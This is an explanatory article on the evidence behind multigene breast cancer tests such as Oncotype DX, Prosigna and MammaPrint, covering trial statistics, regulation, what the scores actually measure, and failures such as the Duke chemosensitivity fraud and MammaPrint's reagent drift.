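Researchers can't prove that two treatments have exactly equal results, because chance always leaves room for some difference. In a non-inferiority trial, they decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. According to The Christie, a cancer hospital that took part in OPTIMA, the trial's researchers consulted patients and clinicians and set the limit at 3 percentage points after five years.

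The share of people alive and free of invasive breast cancer after five years was 91.8% with standard chemotherapy and 90.3% when Prosigna guided treatment. These latest figures come from a median follow-up of 4.0 years. The conference abstract, which Medical Brief's *DNA test helps breast cancer patients avoid chemo* (2026) reprints, gives 91.5% and 90.4%, with a median follow-up of 3.9 years.

A loss of 3 points from 91.8% would leave 88.8%. The formula that links survival to the hazard ratio turns this into a limit on the hazard ratio:

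$HR = \ln(0.888) / \ln(0.918) \approx 1.39$

The trial's estimated hazard ratio was 1.03, after adjustment for differences between patients. CancerNetwork's *Prosigna-Guided Adjuvant Therapy Shows Noninferiority in ER+/HER2– Breast Cancer* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.25. The top of the interval is below the limit of 1.39, so Prosigna-guided treatment was non-inferior. A hazard ratio of 1.25 would lower 91.8% by roughly 2 points, to about 89.9%.

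Among people with low scores, the figures were 94.8% with chemotherapy and 93.6% without it. The hazard ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.40. The worst case is again a loss of about 2 points, against a limit of 3.5 for this group. This is the basis for Stein's statement that chemotherapy would prevent at most two recurrences per 100 such patients treated. The data are also compatible with chemotherapy preventing none.

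A hazard ratio of 1.03 implies a gap of only about 0.2 points at five years, but the observed gap was 1.5 points. The hazard ratio summarises the whole period, whereas the five-year percentages depend heavily on the minority of patients followed for that long. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the five-year percentages alone could not rule out a loss of about 3.4 points, which is over the limit. The overall result therefore depends on the hazard ratio staying fairly steady over time.

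This is less worrying than it sounds. About a third of the patients had high scores and were due to have chemotherapy in both halves of the trial, so any gap between the halves for these patients was probably chance. The other two thirds had low scores and a gap of 1.2 points, so skipping chemotherapy explains only about 0.8 of the overall 1.5. The same rough calculation for low scorers gives a worst case of about 3.1 points, within their limit of 3.5.

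Researchers could directly compare low scorers in the two groups only because they also ran Prosigna on tumours from the group that had standard treatment. Simon and colleagues had warned in 2009 that when a trial randomises patients to have a test or not, many get the same treatment either way, which dilutes any difference between the groups. They doubted that even a huge trial of this kind could convincingly show non-inferiority. Testing the control group's tumours largely deals with this objection.

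Four years of follow-up is short for this cancer. In *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer* (Clinical Advances in Hematology & Oncology, 2026), Kevin Kalinsky, an oncologist at Emory University, says that at least half of recurrences come after the first five years. Stein replies that pooled analyses of many trials show most of chemotherapy's effect on recurrence within those five years, and that its effect did not change over time in TAILORx, MINDACT or RxPONDER. Kalinsky agrees that most of the benefit comes early. Late relapses will reduce the percentages in both groups, but if Stein is right, they should not widen the gap much. TAILORx's small difference after nine years supports this, although its patients were at lower risk. But 63% of OPTIMA's patients had not yet completed five years, and follow-up continues.

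The trial has other limits. About 90% of the patients were White, and nobody was under 40. Public grants of more than £5.7 million paid for most of it, and Veracyte, which makes Prosigna, contributed about £1.8 million in money and testing support, according to the Biomedical Research Centre at University College London Hospitals. Stein also declared financial ties to Veracyte.

### Regulators, guideline panels and payers

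In 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared MammaPrint, the first test it had cleared that uses a formula to combine many measurements into one result. MINDACT did not report until 2016, so the FDA could not have relied on it. The evidence at the time concerned clinical validity. In a study of 307 patients by Buyse and colleagues, for example, 89% of those MammaPrint classed as low risk were alive after ten years, compared with 69% of those it classed as high risk.

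Genomic Health took another route with Oncotype DX. It ran every sample in its own laboratory and sold the result as a service, which made Oncotype DX a laboratory-developed test. US laboratories that offer such tests must comply with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). These rules cover staff, quality control and whether the laboratory measures accurately (analytical validity). They do not require evidence that a score predicts relapse or that patients benefit from it. The FDA had long said it could regulate laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, but it mostly chose not to.

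In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out that exemption. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that these tests are professional services, not devices, and the FDA withdrew it that September. CLIA therefore remains the main federal control on these tests, while companies that sell test kits to other laboratories still need FDA review.

CLIA may now change. The agency that runs it invited comments on the rules until 14 September 2026. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which represents many of the people who develop these tests, told the agency that CLIA, accreditation and professional certification together have produced safe and effective services. Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, expects a proposal to loosen the rules and warns that looser rules could lead to more errors and misdiagnoses.

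Because federal regulators review so little of the clinical evidence for laboratory-developed tests, the specialists who write treatment guidelines have done much of the judging. Not all of them require a randomised trial. *AGO Breast Panel Recommendations for the use of treatment-relevant biomarkers*, the 2026 advice of a German panel, gives the same positive grade to Oncotype DX, MammaPrint, Prosigna and EndoPredict. The first three have evidence from randomised trials, while the evidence for EndoPredict comes mainly from later analyses of patients whom researchers had followed for other purposes.

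Jame Abraham, an oncologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told The ASCO Post that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network prefers Oncotype DX to Prosigna in its US guidelines. Kalinsky thinks OPTIMA is a reason to revisit those guidelines. Kalinsky's hospital still uses Oncotype DX for women past the menopause with up to three affected nodes, because trials of that test have followed patients for longer. It now favours Prosigna for those with four to nine affected nodes who want a test.

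Insurers and health services also have to decide whether a test is worth its price. Iain Macpherson, one of OPTIMA's researchers, argues in AJMC's *OPTIMA* (2026) that they need trials comparing care with the test to care without it, the design that Simon and colleagues thought inefficient. Macpherson estimates that every three Prosigna tests spare two patients chemotherapy. Kalinsky says that US insurers already cover the test. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence will use OPTIMA's results to consider wider access in the National Health Service, and its decision will depend on cost-effectiveness.

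## What did not knowing the mechanism hide?

The researchers could run these trials without knowing why the scores worked, but many people thought they knew. Cancer biologists took a gene set's success at predicting relapse as evidence of what drives the disease, and oncologists widely believed that Oncotype DX mainly measured how fast a tumour's cells divide. Later research undermined both beliefs. The validation studies could not have exposed these errors, because a score predicts equally well whatever people believe about it. The errors began to matter when doctors had to make decisions that the studies hardly covered.

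### Gene sets that had nothing to do with cancer

In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (2011), Venet, Dumont and Detours examined an argument that hundreds of cancer studies had used. Researchers study a process in animals or cultured cells, find genes whose activity changes with it, and show that these genes predict how long patients survive. They conclude that the process matters in human cancer.

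To test this reasoning, Venet and colleagues used negative controls, gene sets that should have shown no connection with cancer. One set came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal. Another came from the brains of mice that had suffered "social defeat" by other mice, and a third from skin cells taken from different parts of the body. Each set divided 295 Dutch breast cancer patients into two groups with significantly different survival.

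More than 90% of randomly chosen sets of over 100 genes were also significantly associated with survival. The study then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the signatures did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, including 11 that did worse than the typical random set.

About 5% of single genes would pass the usual statistical test by chance, but in these patients 26% passed. The associations were therefore real, but most of them had the same source.

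That source was cell division, or proliferation. Venet and colleagues built an index of it from 131 genes that rise and fall with PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, in healthy tissues. They then subtracted the part of each gene's activity in the tumours that followed the index. This removed almost all of the association with survival for both published and random signatures, although a few published ones stayed strong. To check that the subtraction had not damaged the data, they repeated it with the index values shuffled among the patients, and the signatures predicted as well as they had before any subtraction.

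More than half of all the genes measured (58%) correlated with the index, so deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature does not remove the effect. A simple model shows why large random sets do so well. Suppose each gene has only a weak correlation $r$ with proliferation, and everything else that affects it is noise unrelated to the other genes. The average of $k$ such genes then correlates with proliferation at

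$\rho_k = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1 - r^2)/k}}$

If each gene's correlation with a shared signal, $r$, is 0.2, the average of ten genes has a correlation of 0.54 with that signal, and the average of 100 genes has a correlation of 0.90. Real genes also share other variation, so the true figures would be lower, but averaging still cancels much of the noise and leaves the weak signal the genes have in common.

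In *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) objected that a random gene set which succeeds in one group of patients should fail in others. They tried the social-defeat genes on 261 other patients and got hazard ratios of about 0.8 to 1.2, compared with 2.4 in the Dutch group. But all of their patients had HER2-positive tumours, and proliferation predicts outcomes mostly in tumours with oestrogen receptors, so the poor result follows from Venet and colleagues' explanation. Venet and colleagues had also repeated their wider analysis in a second group of patients, where about half of the 1,890 gene sets they took from a general biomedical database still predicted survival. Liu and colleagues were defending a signature of their own, but they accepted the main remedy of comparing any new signature with 1,000 random ones.

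A score can still be used for prediction, as Venet and colleagues point out. They draw an analogy with television sets per household, which correlate with life expectancy because both rise with national wealth. An insurer could use television sets to forecast life expectancy, but handing them out would not make anyone live longer. The forecast would also get worse if televisions became so cheap that poor countries had as many as rich ones. To foresee this, an insurer would have to know that wealth explained the pattern, not just that past forecasts had been accurate.

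Venet and colleagues stress that their study does not show that rapid cell division causes relapse. Rapid division may itself be a sign of something else.

### Why different gene lists predict about equally well

Ein-Dor and colleagues had already found in 2005 that many different sets of genes predict breast cancer outcomes about equally well. According to figures quoted by Venet and colleagues, 1,234 of the 5,852 genes analysed were associated with outcome. Because so many genes carry similar information, small differences between groups of patients can determine which 70 rank highest.

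Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues (2008), in *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, showed this on a larger scale. They compared nine signatures, including the genes in Oncotype DX and MammaPrint, using data from 2,833 tumours. The signatures had few genes in common but predicted about equally well. When the researchers split each signature into its proliferation genes and the rest, the proliferation genes alone predicted as well as the whole signature, and in one case better, while the remaining genes usually did worse.

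An accurate forecast does not depend on one particular choice of genes, which is good for anyone who only wants a prediction. It also means that a biologist cannot infer a gene's importance from its presence on a list, because another team with different patients might have left that gene out and produced an equally good test.

The single explanation that seemed, by 2008, to account for why the tests worked was largely wrong for the most widely used test in the patients who receive it.

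### What Oncotype DX mostly measures

There were good reasons to think that Oncotype DX measured proliferation. Five of its 16 cancer genes belong to the proliferation group, which also has the largest weight in the formula. Buus, Sestak and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular Drivers of Oncotype DX, Prosigna, EndoPredict, and the Breast Cancer Index*, checked this in 785 postmenopausal women with hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative cancer who had taken hormone treatment without chemotherapy. The makers of the four tests each analysed RNA from the same tumours without knowing how the patients had fared. Buus and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in each score, a measure of how far patients' scores differ, the proliferation and oestrogen groups in Oncotype DX could explain:

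| Test | Explained by proliferation genes | Explained by oestrogen genes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oncotype DX | 19.4% | 59.1% |
| Prosigna | 72.5% | 0.6% |
| EndoPredict | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Breast Cancer Index | 54.3% | 2.7% |

The floor on the proliferation reading explains much of the surprise. In 614 of the 785 tumours (78%) the reading was below the floor, so differences in proliferation among these tumours had no effect on their scores. The oestrogen group has no floor, and a difference of two units there moves the score by 13.6 points, more than the 12.5-point spread across the middle half of these patients.

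The formula had been public for about 16 years by then, but nobody could tell from it how much each reading varies among the patients who take the test. Differences between groups of patients probably also explain the apparent conflict with Wirapati and colleagues. Their data included many tumours without oestrogen receptors or with high HER2, most of which divide fast. Oncotype DX is meant for hormone-sensitive cancers, which often divide slowly enough to fall below the floor.

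The mistake had practical consequences. In an earlier comparison on the same collection of tumours, Oncotype DX's forecasts weakened sharply between five and ten years after diagnosis, while the other three tests still separated patients well. Buus and colleagues suggest that hormone treatment is responsible. Women whose tumours have very active oestrogen genes benefit most from it, so they do well and have low scores. These women stopped treatment after five years and lost much of that advantage, and the oestrogen group then no longer predicted outcomes in these patients. A pooled analysis of 74,194 women is consistent with this explanation. High activity of the progesterone receptor, which belongs to the oestrogen group, was associated with better outcomes only in the first five years.

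If this is right, the minus sign on the oestrogen group in the formula reflects to a considerable extent how well hormone treatment works, not just how mild the tumour is. The score should also stay more accurate among women who take hormone treatment for longer. Buus and colleagues caution that they do not know how far their finding applies to other patients.

### When two validated tests disagree

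The correlation between Oncotype DX and Prosigna scores in these women was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the tests ranked every patient in the same order. Buus and colleagues left out tumour size, which Prosigna also counts. The tests agree better at the top of the range, and almost all women with an Oncotype DX score of 31 or more had Prosigna scores above the median. But a slow-growing tumour with weak oestrogen signals can get a fairly high score from Oncotype DX and a low one from Prosigna.

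It might seem that one of the two tests must then be wrong about the patient. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose 500 women take tests A and B, and the table gives the number who relapse within ten years:

| | Low risk on B | High risk on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk on A | 8 of 200 (4%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| High risk on A | 12 of 100 (12%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

Test A rates 300 women as low risk, and 20 of them (about 7%) relapse. Test B rates 200 women as high risk, and 40 of them (20%) relapse. A woman in both groups would hear 7% from one laboratory and 20% from the other, and both figures would be accurate for the group that each laboratory had studied. But among women who share both of her results, 12% relapse. Finding that number requires running both tests on the same patients and following them up.

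Even a good estimate of a woman's risk of relapse would not settle whether she needs chemotherapy. Each of the big trials used only one multigene test to guide treatment, so their results do not show what happens when a woman who scores low on one test and high on another goes without chemotherapy. Jame Abraham told The ASCO Post that nobody had worked out how the two scores relate.

Knowing what each test measures helps a doctor weigh the results. Buus and colleagues suggest that how much weight each result gets might depend on the clinical situation. A woman who has finished five years of hormone treatment and wants to know her risk of a late relapse would probably learn more from Prosigna. The study offers no such simple rule for a woman just starting treatment.

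Agreement between tests is also stronger evidence that they are right when they measure different things. Two scores that both track proliferation may agree because they share the same errors.

### Chemotherapy in women before the menopause

Some younger women were an exception to TAILORx's main result. The trial's main report, *Adjuvant chemotherapy guided by a 21 gene expression assay* (2018), found that the benefit of chemotherapy depended on the combination of age and score, and that some women aged 50 or younger with scores from 16 to 25 did benefit. *Gene Expression Signatures for Guiding Initial Therapy in ER+/HER2- Early Breast Cancer* reports that among premenopausal women in this age group, distant recurrence at nine years was lower with chemotherapy by 1.6 percentage points for scores of 16 to 20 and by 6.5 points for scores of 21 to 25.

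Premenopausal women in RxPONDER also benefited from chemotherapy, and the difference was larger for invasive disease of any kind than for distant recurrence alone. After five years, 93.9% were alive and free of invasive disease with chemotherapy, compared with 89.0% without it. *Clinical Utility of Multigene Profiling Assays in Early-Stage Invasive Breast Cancer*, a guideline from Ontario, gives a hazard ratio of 0.60 in favour of chemotherapy.

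The two main explanations lead to different treatments. Chemotherapy may kill more cancer cells in younger women. *Real-world use of multigene signatures in early breast cancer* describes evidence that oestrogen-related genes are less active and immune genes more active in their tumours, which might make the tumours more sensitive to the drugs. Alternatively, the benefit may come from a side effect. Chemotherapy often stops the ovaries from working, and before the menopause the ovaries are the body's main source of oestrogen, on which these cancers depend. Other drugs can suppress the ovaries, so if the second explanation is correct, many women are going through chemotherapy for an effect they could get from a gentler treatment.

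The ages of the women who benefited fit ovarian suppression better than a direct effect on cancer cells. In TAILORx the benefit occurred mainly in women between 40 and 50, and among those aged 46 to 50 it appeared only in women who had not reached the menopause. In RxPONDER, premenopausal women aged 50 or over had no detectable benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.98. Ovarian suppression would explain this pattern, because the older women were close to losing their ovarian oestrogen anyway and the ovaries of much younger women are more likely to recover from chemotherapy. A sharp peak in the forties is harder to explain by a direct effect on cancer cells. But these are comparisons within small subgroups, and the trials did not randomly assign anyone to have their ovaries suppressed. ECOG-ACRIN, the trial group for TAILORx, called the cause unclear in its announcement, *TAILORx trial finds most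 women with early breast cancer do not benefit*. Lopetegui-Lia, Gokun and colleagues (2026) still describe it as unknown in *Adjuvant chemotherapy and overall survival in premenopausal women*.

OPTIMA is a better comparison because its hormone treatment for premenopausal women included at least three years of ovarian suppression. In RxPONDER, only about 16% of premenopausal women on hormone treatment alone had ovarian suppression, Kevin Kalinsky told Clinical Advances in Hematology & Oncology. Among OPTIMA's premenopausal patients with low Prosigna scores, 95.5% in the chemotherapy group were alive and free of invasive breast cancer after five years, compared with 94.2% in the group that skipped chemotherapy. The hazard ratio for skipping it was 1.04, so there was little sign that chemotherapy added anything once both groups had ovarian suppression.

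The 95% confidence interval, however, runs from 0.60 to 1.80. Skipping chemotherapy could therefore have raised the share of women who did well from 95.5% to about 97.3%, or lowered it to about 92.0%. An interval this wide suggests that only about 50 recurrences or deaths had occurred in the subgroup. RxPONDER's hazard ratio of 0.60 for having chemotherapy is equivalent to 1.67 for skipping it, which is inside OPTIMA's interval. OPTIMA therefore fits the ovarian explanation but cannot rule out a benefit from chemotherapy as large, in relative terms, as RxPONDER's.

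Applying OPTIMA's result to a 45-year-old woman with an Oncotype DX score of 22 would also be risky. OPTIMA used Prosigna, which picks out different patients than Oncotype DX does, and it did not test whether women in her position can rely on ovarian suppression instead of chemotherapy. Kalinsky's hospital has switched to Prosigna for premenopausal women over 40 with one to three affected nodes.

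A trial called OFSET is testing the Oncotype DX version of the question directly. According to NRG Oncology's *NRG-BR009*, it aims to find out whether adding chemotherapy to hormone treatment and ovarian suppression makes the cancer less likely to return. Lopetegui-Lia and colleagues report that recruitment has been difficult and that mature results are several years away. They also analysed US records of 19,419 women under 50. Among those with scores of 21 to 25, women who had chemotherapy had a 76% lower hazard of death than those who did not. This effect is much larger than the trials would suggest, and differences between the women who chose chemotherapy and those who did not probably explain part of it. The records do not include who had ovarian suppression, so they cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

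The score may also be less stable in younger women. Bernhardt and colleagues calculated it twice for 25 women, using samples taken from the same tumour an average of 18 days apart. The two results differed by more than 4 points in seven of the 16 women under 50, but in only one of the nine older women. The researchers suspect the menstrual cycle is the cause, but they had no record of where each woman was in hers. Most of the variation came from the proliferation and HER2 genes. The commercial test would probably have hidden some of it, because it sets a minimum score for each of those gene groups and the researchers' version did not.

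### Patients the validation studies hardly included

Researchers noticed the problem in premenopausal women because thousands of them had joined the trials. A similar problem in a smaller group could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that 50 of the 300 low scorers in the earlier invented validation study belonged to a minority whose risk of relapse was 12% instead of 6%. The low scorers would have about 21 relapses instead of 18, and the score would still look excellent. Even if someone examined the 50 women separately, they would expect to find only about six relapses instead of three, and chance alone would produce six or more about one time in 13 if the women's risk were really 6%.

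The developers of these tests largely neglected age and menopausal status, according to *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice*. Scarce evidence can lead to overtreatment as well as undertreatment. In a pooled analysis cited in *Using Breast Cancer Gene Expression Signatures in Clinical Practice*, patients aged 40 or under with low-risk results were more likely than older patients to have chemotherapy, although their prognosis was excellent.

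New treatments also mean that patients today can differ from those in the trials. Women at higher risk can now take abemaciclib or ribociclib, drugs that block proteins cells need in order to divide. OPTIMA's researchers designed the trial before regulators approved these drugs for early breast cancer. Most patients in the trials of the new drugs had already had chemotherapy, so Lopetegui-Lia and colleagues say that nobody has established whether chemotherapy still provides any added benefit for women who take them.

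Two of the most important studies here provide little direct evidence about Black women. Of the 785 women Buus and colleagues studied, more than 99% were White, so at most seven were not. OPTIMA's patients were also mostly White. A test could rank Black women correctly by risk and still understate the risk for all of them. Even a strong association between score and relapse, then, would not show that a score of 16 means the same risk for a Black patient as for a White one.

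Larger sets of records could help to answer this. The US data that Lopetegui-Lia and colleagues used include 1,996 Black women, about 10% of the total, but their survival models adjust for age, score and affected lymph nodes, not for race. The data also lack Oncotype DX scores for three quarters of the women at high enough risk to qualify for both new drugs. Black women made up a somewhat larger share of this group (12.5%) than of the women who qualified for neither drug (9.8%).

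If a low Oncotype DX score depends heavily on how well hormone treatment works, as the findings of Buus and colleagues suggest, it may understate the risk in any group of women who often have to stop the tablets early, for example because of side effects or cost. Researchers who thought the score mainly measured cell division would have had less reason to check for this.

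## Which opaque tests failed, and what exposed them?

Oncotype DX kept predicting well even though many people misunderstood what it measured. Other opaque tests gave wrong results because of ordinary mistakes with data or samples, and these are hard to notice when nobody knows what the right answer should look like. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, point out that researchers who use a single marker often know that a high value is a bad sign. Nobody has that intuition about 50 genes at once, so users have to trust that the developers built the test correctly.

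### Drug signatures built on mislabelled data

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for choosing chemotherapy drugs by gene activity. They used public drug-test results for the NCI60, a panel of cancer cells grown in the laboratory. For each drug, they picked the cells it harmed most and those it harmed least, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and built a model that classified a patient's tumour as sensitive or resistant. They reported success with several common drugs. Oncologists badly wanted such a test, and other papers had cited the study 212 times by August 2009.

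Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas hoped to use the method, so two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce it. The published description left out so many steps that they had to work backwards from the posted numbers and figures. They first sent questions to Duke on 8 November 2006 and first reported errors on 21 November, according to Baggerly (2025) in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*.

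One error was in the gene lists. The Duke list had probe 31321 where the reanalysis found 31322, and 32307 where it found 32308. Somebody had shifted the entries by one row, so nearly every entry named the gene next to the correct one in the table. The software may still have used the right rows. But anyone who built a test from the published list would have measured the wrong genes, and any biological explanation based on the list would have been about the wrong genes too.

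A later paper from the same group did give a biological explanation for its signature for the drug cisplatin. It said that the signature included ERCC1 and ERCC4, genes that help cells repair DNA, and that DNA repair is a known way for tumours to resist cisplatin. When Baggerly and Coombes shifted the list by one row, 41 of its 45 entries matched what the software produced. The other four were two entries for ERCC1, one for ERCC4 and one for another DNA repair gene, FANCM. The software had not selected any of these four, so the explanation, though plausible, relied on genes that were not in the signature. Two of the four were not on the type of chip that had supplied the data.

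Reversed labels were a more dangerous problem, because a model trained on them may separate patients perfectly but recommend the drug to the patients it will not help. For the drug doxorubicin, the 2006 paper counted 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients in its test data, but the data sets it cited had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. The two groups were also reversed in the training data, which listed the cell line NCI/ADR-RES as sensitive. "ADR-RES" is short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

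The test data also contained repeats. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke team replied that its approach was "reproducible and robust", then replaced the file with a list of 95 samples. Fifteen of those were repeats, and six of the repeats were labeled both sensitive and resistant.

Most patients get several drugs together, so the researchers also had to combine the predictions for single drugs. Baggerly and Coombes worked out that the researchers had used a different rule for each of three drug combinations. The rule for four drugs added up the predicted probabilities that a tumour was sensitive to each one, then subtracted the product of all four. If each probability is 0.5, this gives about 1.94, which cannot be a probability, so the researchers forced all the results into the range from 0 to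 1. The second rule took the higher of two drugs' probabilities, and the third multiplied the sum of three by five eighths and subtracted a quarter. A study of patients from a European breast cancer trial then reported that the signatures could raise the response rate from 44% to 70%. The study was presented as validation, but it is unclear what was validated, because each combination had a new rule.

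Another flaw in that study was that the laboratory had measured all the patients on one drug combination in a separate batch, on a different scanner, so nobody could tell whether a difference came from the treatment or the machine. For the best-performing single drug, the study reported an AUC of 0.943. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who responded has a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The closest Baggerly and Coombes could get to that figure was 0.348. They also ran the general method without the errors, and its predictions were no better than chance.

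For most of these checks, the statisticians did not need a theory of why the signatures should work. They counted patients, looked for identical columns, compared lists and read the dates stored in the files.

### Four years to stop the trials

In June 2009 the statisticians learned that clinical trials were using the signatures to choose patients' drugs. Duke had begun two of these trials in 2007 and a third later, and the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida had also started one after the first two. One of the Duke trials assigned people with advanced lung cancer to a combination containing either cisplatin or pemetrexed, and the pemetrexed signature had its labels reversed.

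Their paper appeared online in September 2009. Moffitt ended its trial in October, and Duke suspended its own and opened an investigation. During the investigation, the Duke team posted new data on 59 tumour samples it had used to validate the cisplatin and pemetrexed predictors. Baggerly and Coombes report in *Modifications to "Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines"*, their web page on later events, that at least 43 of the samples were mislabelled. They could not identify the other 16 because the genes were so badly scrambled. They sent this analysis to Duke and the National Cancer Institute in November.

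In January 2010 Duke announced that the investigation was over and that it intended to restart the trials, but it would not release the reviewers' report. The statisticians got a redacted copy that spring through a freedom of information request, and Baggerly says it did not mention their November analysis. *Nature* later reported that Duke's deans and the acting head of its ethics board had withheld the analysis from the outside reviewers.

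The decisive event concerned a credential rather than the statistics. In July 2010 a trade newsletter, *The Cancer Letter*, reported that one of the trials' leaders had claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar, which the Rhodes foundation disputed. Within days, 33 biostatisticians and bioinformaticians wrote to the head of the National Cancer Institute, and Duke suspended the trials again. In October Nevins called for the retraction of the cisplatin paper. Duke ended the trials on 9 November 2010, four years and a day after the first questions, and the retraction of the 2006 paper began later that month. In 2015 a federal investigation found fraud.

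The trials had enrolled 117 patients. At least 11 lawsuits ended in settlements, the last in 2015. It is hard to say how many patients did worse because of the signatures, since researchers used them to choose among drugs that doctors were already using.

The researchers claimed to have validated the signatures on independent patients, but nobody outside the team could rerun the work and the formula kept changing, so it would be wrong to blame outcome validation for this. The conditions Simon and colleagues set out in 2009, including a locked test and laboratory staff who do not know how patients fared, would have ruled out much of what happened. But deliberate fraud could still go undetected under those conditions if the same team controlled both the predictions and the outcome data.

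### The Institute of Medicine's rules

The affair led the Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, to publish a report in March 2012. The institute recommended that developers make their data and computer code available, and that they lock the whole procedure, from raw reading to final result, before confirming it on samples not used to build it. It said a test should guide treatment in a trial only after these steps.

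Data without code would not have been enough. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 gene-activity studies in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to deposit their raw data. The surveyors could not reproduce ten of them, even in principle. Duke's posted files also contained wrong labels, which the statisticians caught because they could trace many of the samples to their original source. Researchers therefore also need to disclose where each sample came from.

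A test can still be accurate when its data are unpublished. The detailed data behind the Oncotype DX formula were not public either, yet that test performed well in trials run by other people. Publication makes it easier to find mistakes before patients depend on a test, but a company with trade secrets to protect may not want to publish.

### A blood test that detected how samples were handled

An earlier case involved no suggestion of fraud. In 2002 Emanuel Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern of proteins in blood could reveal ovarian cancer. A mass spectrometer sorted the molecules in each sample by mass and recorded the signal strength at thousands of points. A computer then searched for a handful of points that together separated women with cancer from women without it, but nobody knew which proteins produced the signals. In samples held back for testing,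 the pattern identified all 50 cancers and cleared 63 of 66 women without the disease.

The result caused excitement because doctors usually find ovarian cancer late. The researchers posted data from this and later experiments, so outsiders could analyze them. Baggerly, Coombes and their colleague Jeffrey Morris compared three of the data sets and published their findings in 2004. Points in the signal that separated cancer from non-cancer samples well in one experiment did not do so in the others. In one data set, they could tell the two groups apart using a part of the signal that was machine noise and carried no information about proteins. This worked as a negative control. If even the noise differs between two groups of samples, the laboratory must have handled the groups differently.

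This can invalidate a test on held-back samples. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 healthy samples on Monday, adjusts the machine on Tuesday, and runs 100 cancer samples on Wednesday. An analyst trains a model on half of each group and tests it on the other half. The model may score 100% by detecting the adjustment, which separates the test samples as well as it does the training samples. The model would be useless to a hospital that ran every patient's sample on the same machine on the same day. Running the samples in random order would have prevented the problem, as would testing the model on samples that another laboratory had collected and processed.

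Baggerly and Coombes describe the protein experiments they had reanalysed as cases of "complete confounding", meaning that a technical difference exactly matched the difference between patients. The developers of the ovarian test disputed the criticism. A company had planned to sell a version called OvaCheck, but the FDA intervened in 2004 and the test never reached the market, so it probably harmed no patients directly. If it had been sold, it could have harmed many, even if the published accuracy had been real. At that accuracy, it would wrongly flag 3 in 66 women without the disease. In a population where one woman in 2,500 has the disease, that means more than 100 false alarms for every cancer found, and some of the women wrongly flagged might have had surgery to check.

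### A sound test that drifted

MammaPrint had been validated far better than either of these, but it went wrong in the middle of MINDACT, the trial meant to establish its clinical utility. Agendia, which makes MammaPrint, tested every tumour in the trial at its Amsterdam laboratory, using a commercial solution called RNA-Bee to extract RNA from the tissue. *Controlling technical variation amongst 6693 patient microarrays of the randomized MINDACT trial* (Jacob, Witteveen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the supplier changed the solution without telling anyone. From 24 May 2009 to 30 January 2010, the test labelled too many tumours high risk.

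MammaPrint's laboratory puts a tumour's RNA on the chip together with a standard reference RNA and records the ratio between the two for each gene. Agendia had made its reference by pooling RNA from more than 100 tumours, all extracted with the old solution. Changing the solution therefore altered the tumour's side of the ratio but not the reference side. Agendia corrected this by making a new reference with the new solution.

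Jacob and colleagues do not explain how Agendia noticed the shift or why it took eight months, but their description of the laboratory's routine suggests how its checks could have missed it. Every patient's sample passed the checks on RNA quality and quantity, but RNA can be intact and plentiful while the readings for particular genes are off. The laboratory also ran control samples with known scores in every batch. If it had extracted the RNA for those controls in advance, they would have skipped the extraction step, which was the only one that had changed.

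The main MINDACT paper reports that 162 women wrongly received a high-risk result, that 28 of them had chemotherapy because of it, and that the change left nobody undertreated. *Supplementary Appendix* (Cardoso, van't Veer and Bogaerts, 2016) attributes 153 corrections to the solution and another 19 to "other/combination", which may account for the difference from 162. Counting corrections made for any reason, the trial moved 170 genomic results from high risk to low and only 6 from low to high.

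The figure of 28 probably understates the effect. The trial counted chemotherapy as inappropriate only if its rules would never have allowed it, which means only for women whose corrected clinical and genomic risks were both low. Another 70 women at high clinical risk had their genomic result corrected from high to low. They had been assigned to chemotherapy automatically, whereas a correct result would have put them among the women whose treatment the trial chose at random, and about half would have been assigned to go without it. Not all 70 errors came from the solution, but including these women could roughly double the count. (Doctors made mistakes with ordinary facts as well. The trial corrected the clinical risk of 103 women, mostly because of errors about things like tumour size or affected lymph nodes.)

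Patients outside the trial seem to have been affected too. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Agendia MammaPrint* (2010) records that for about six months, roughly 15% of results gave a 29% risk of recurrence when the correct figure was 10%. From 3 March 2010, company representatives visited the doctors with corrected results. The record gives no cause, but the dates, direction and size of the error fit the change of solution. If women joined MINDACT at a steady pace, about 1,000 joined during the shift, and 162 of those is 16%.

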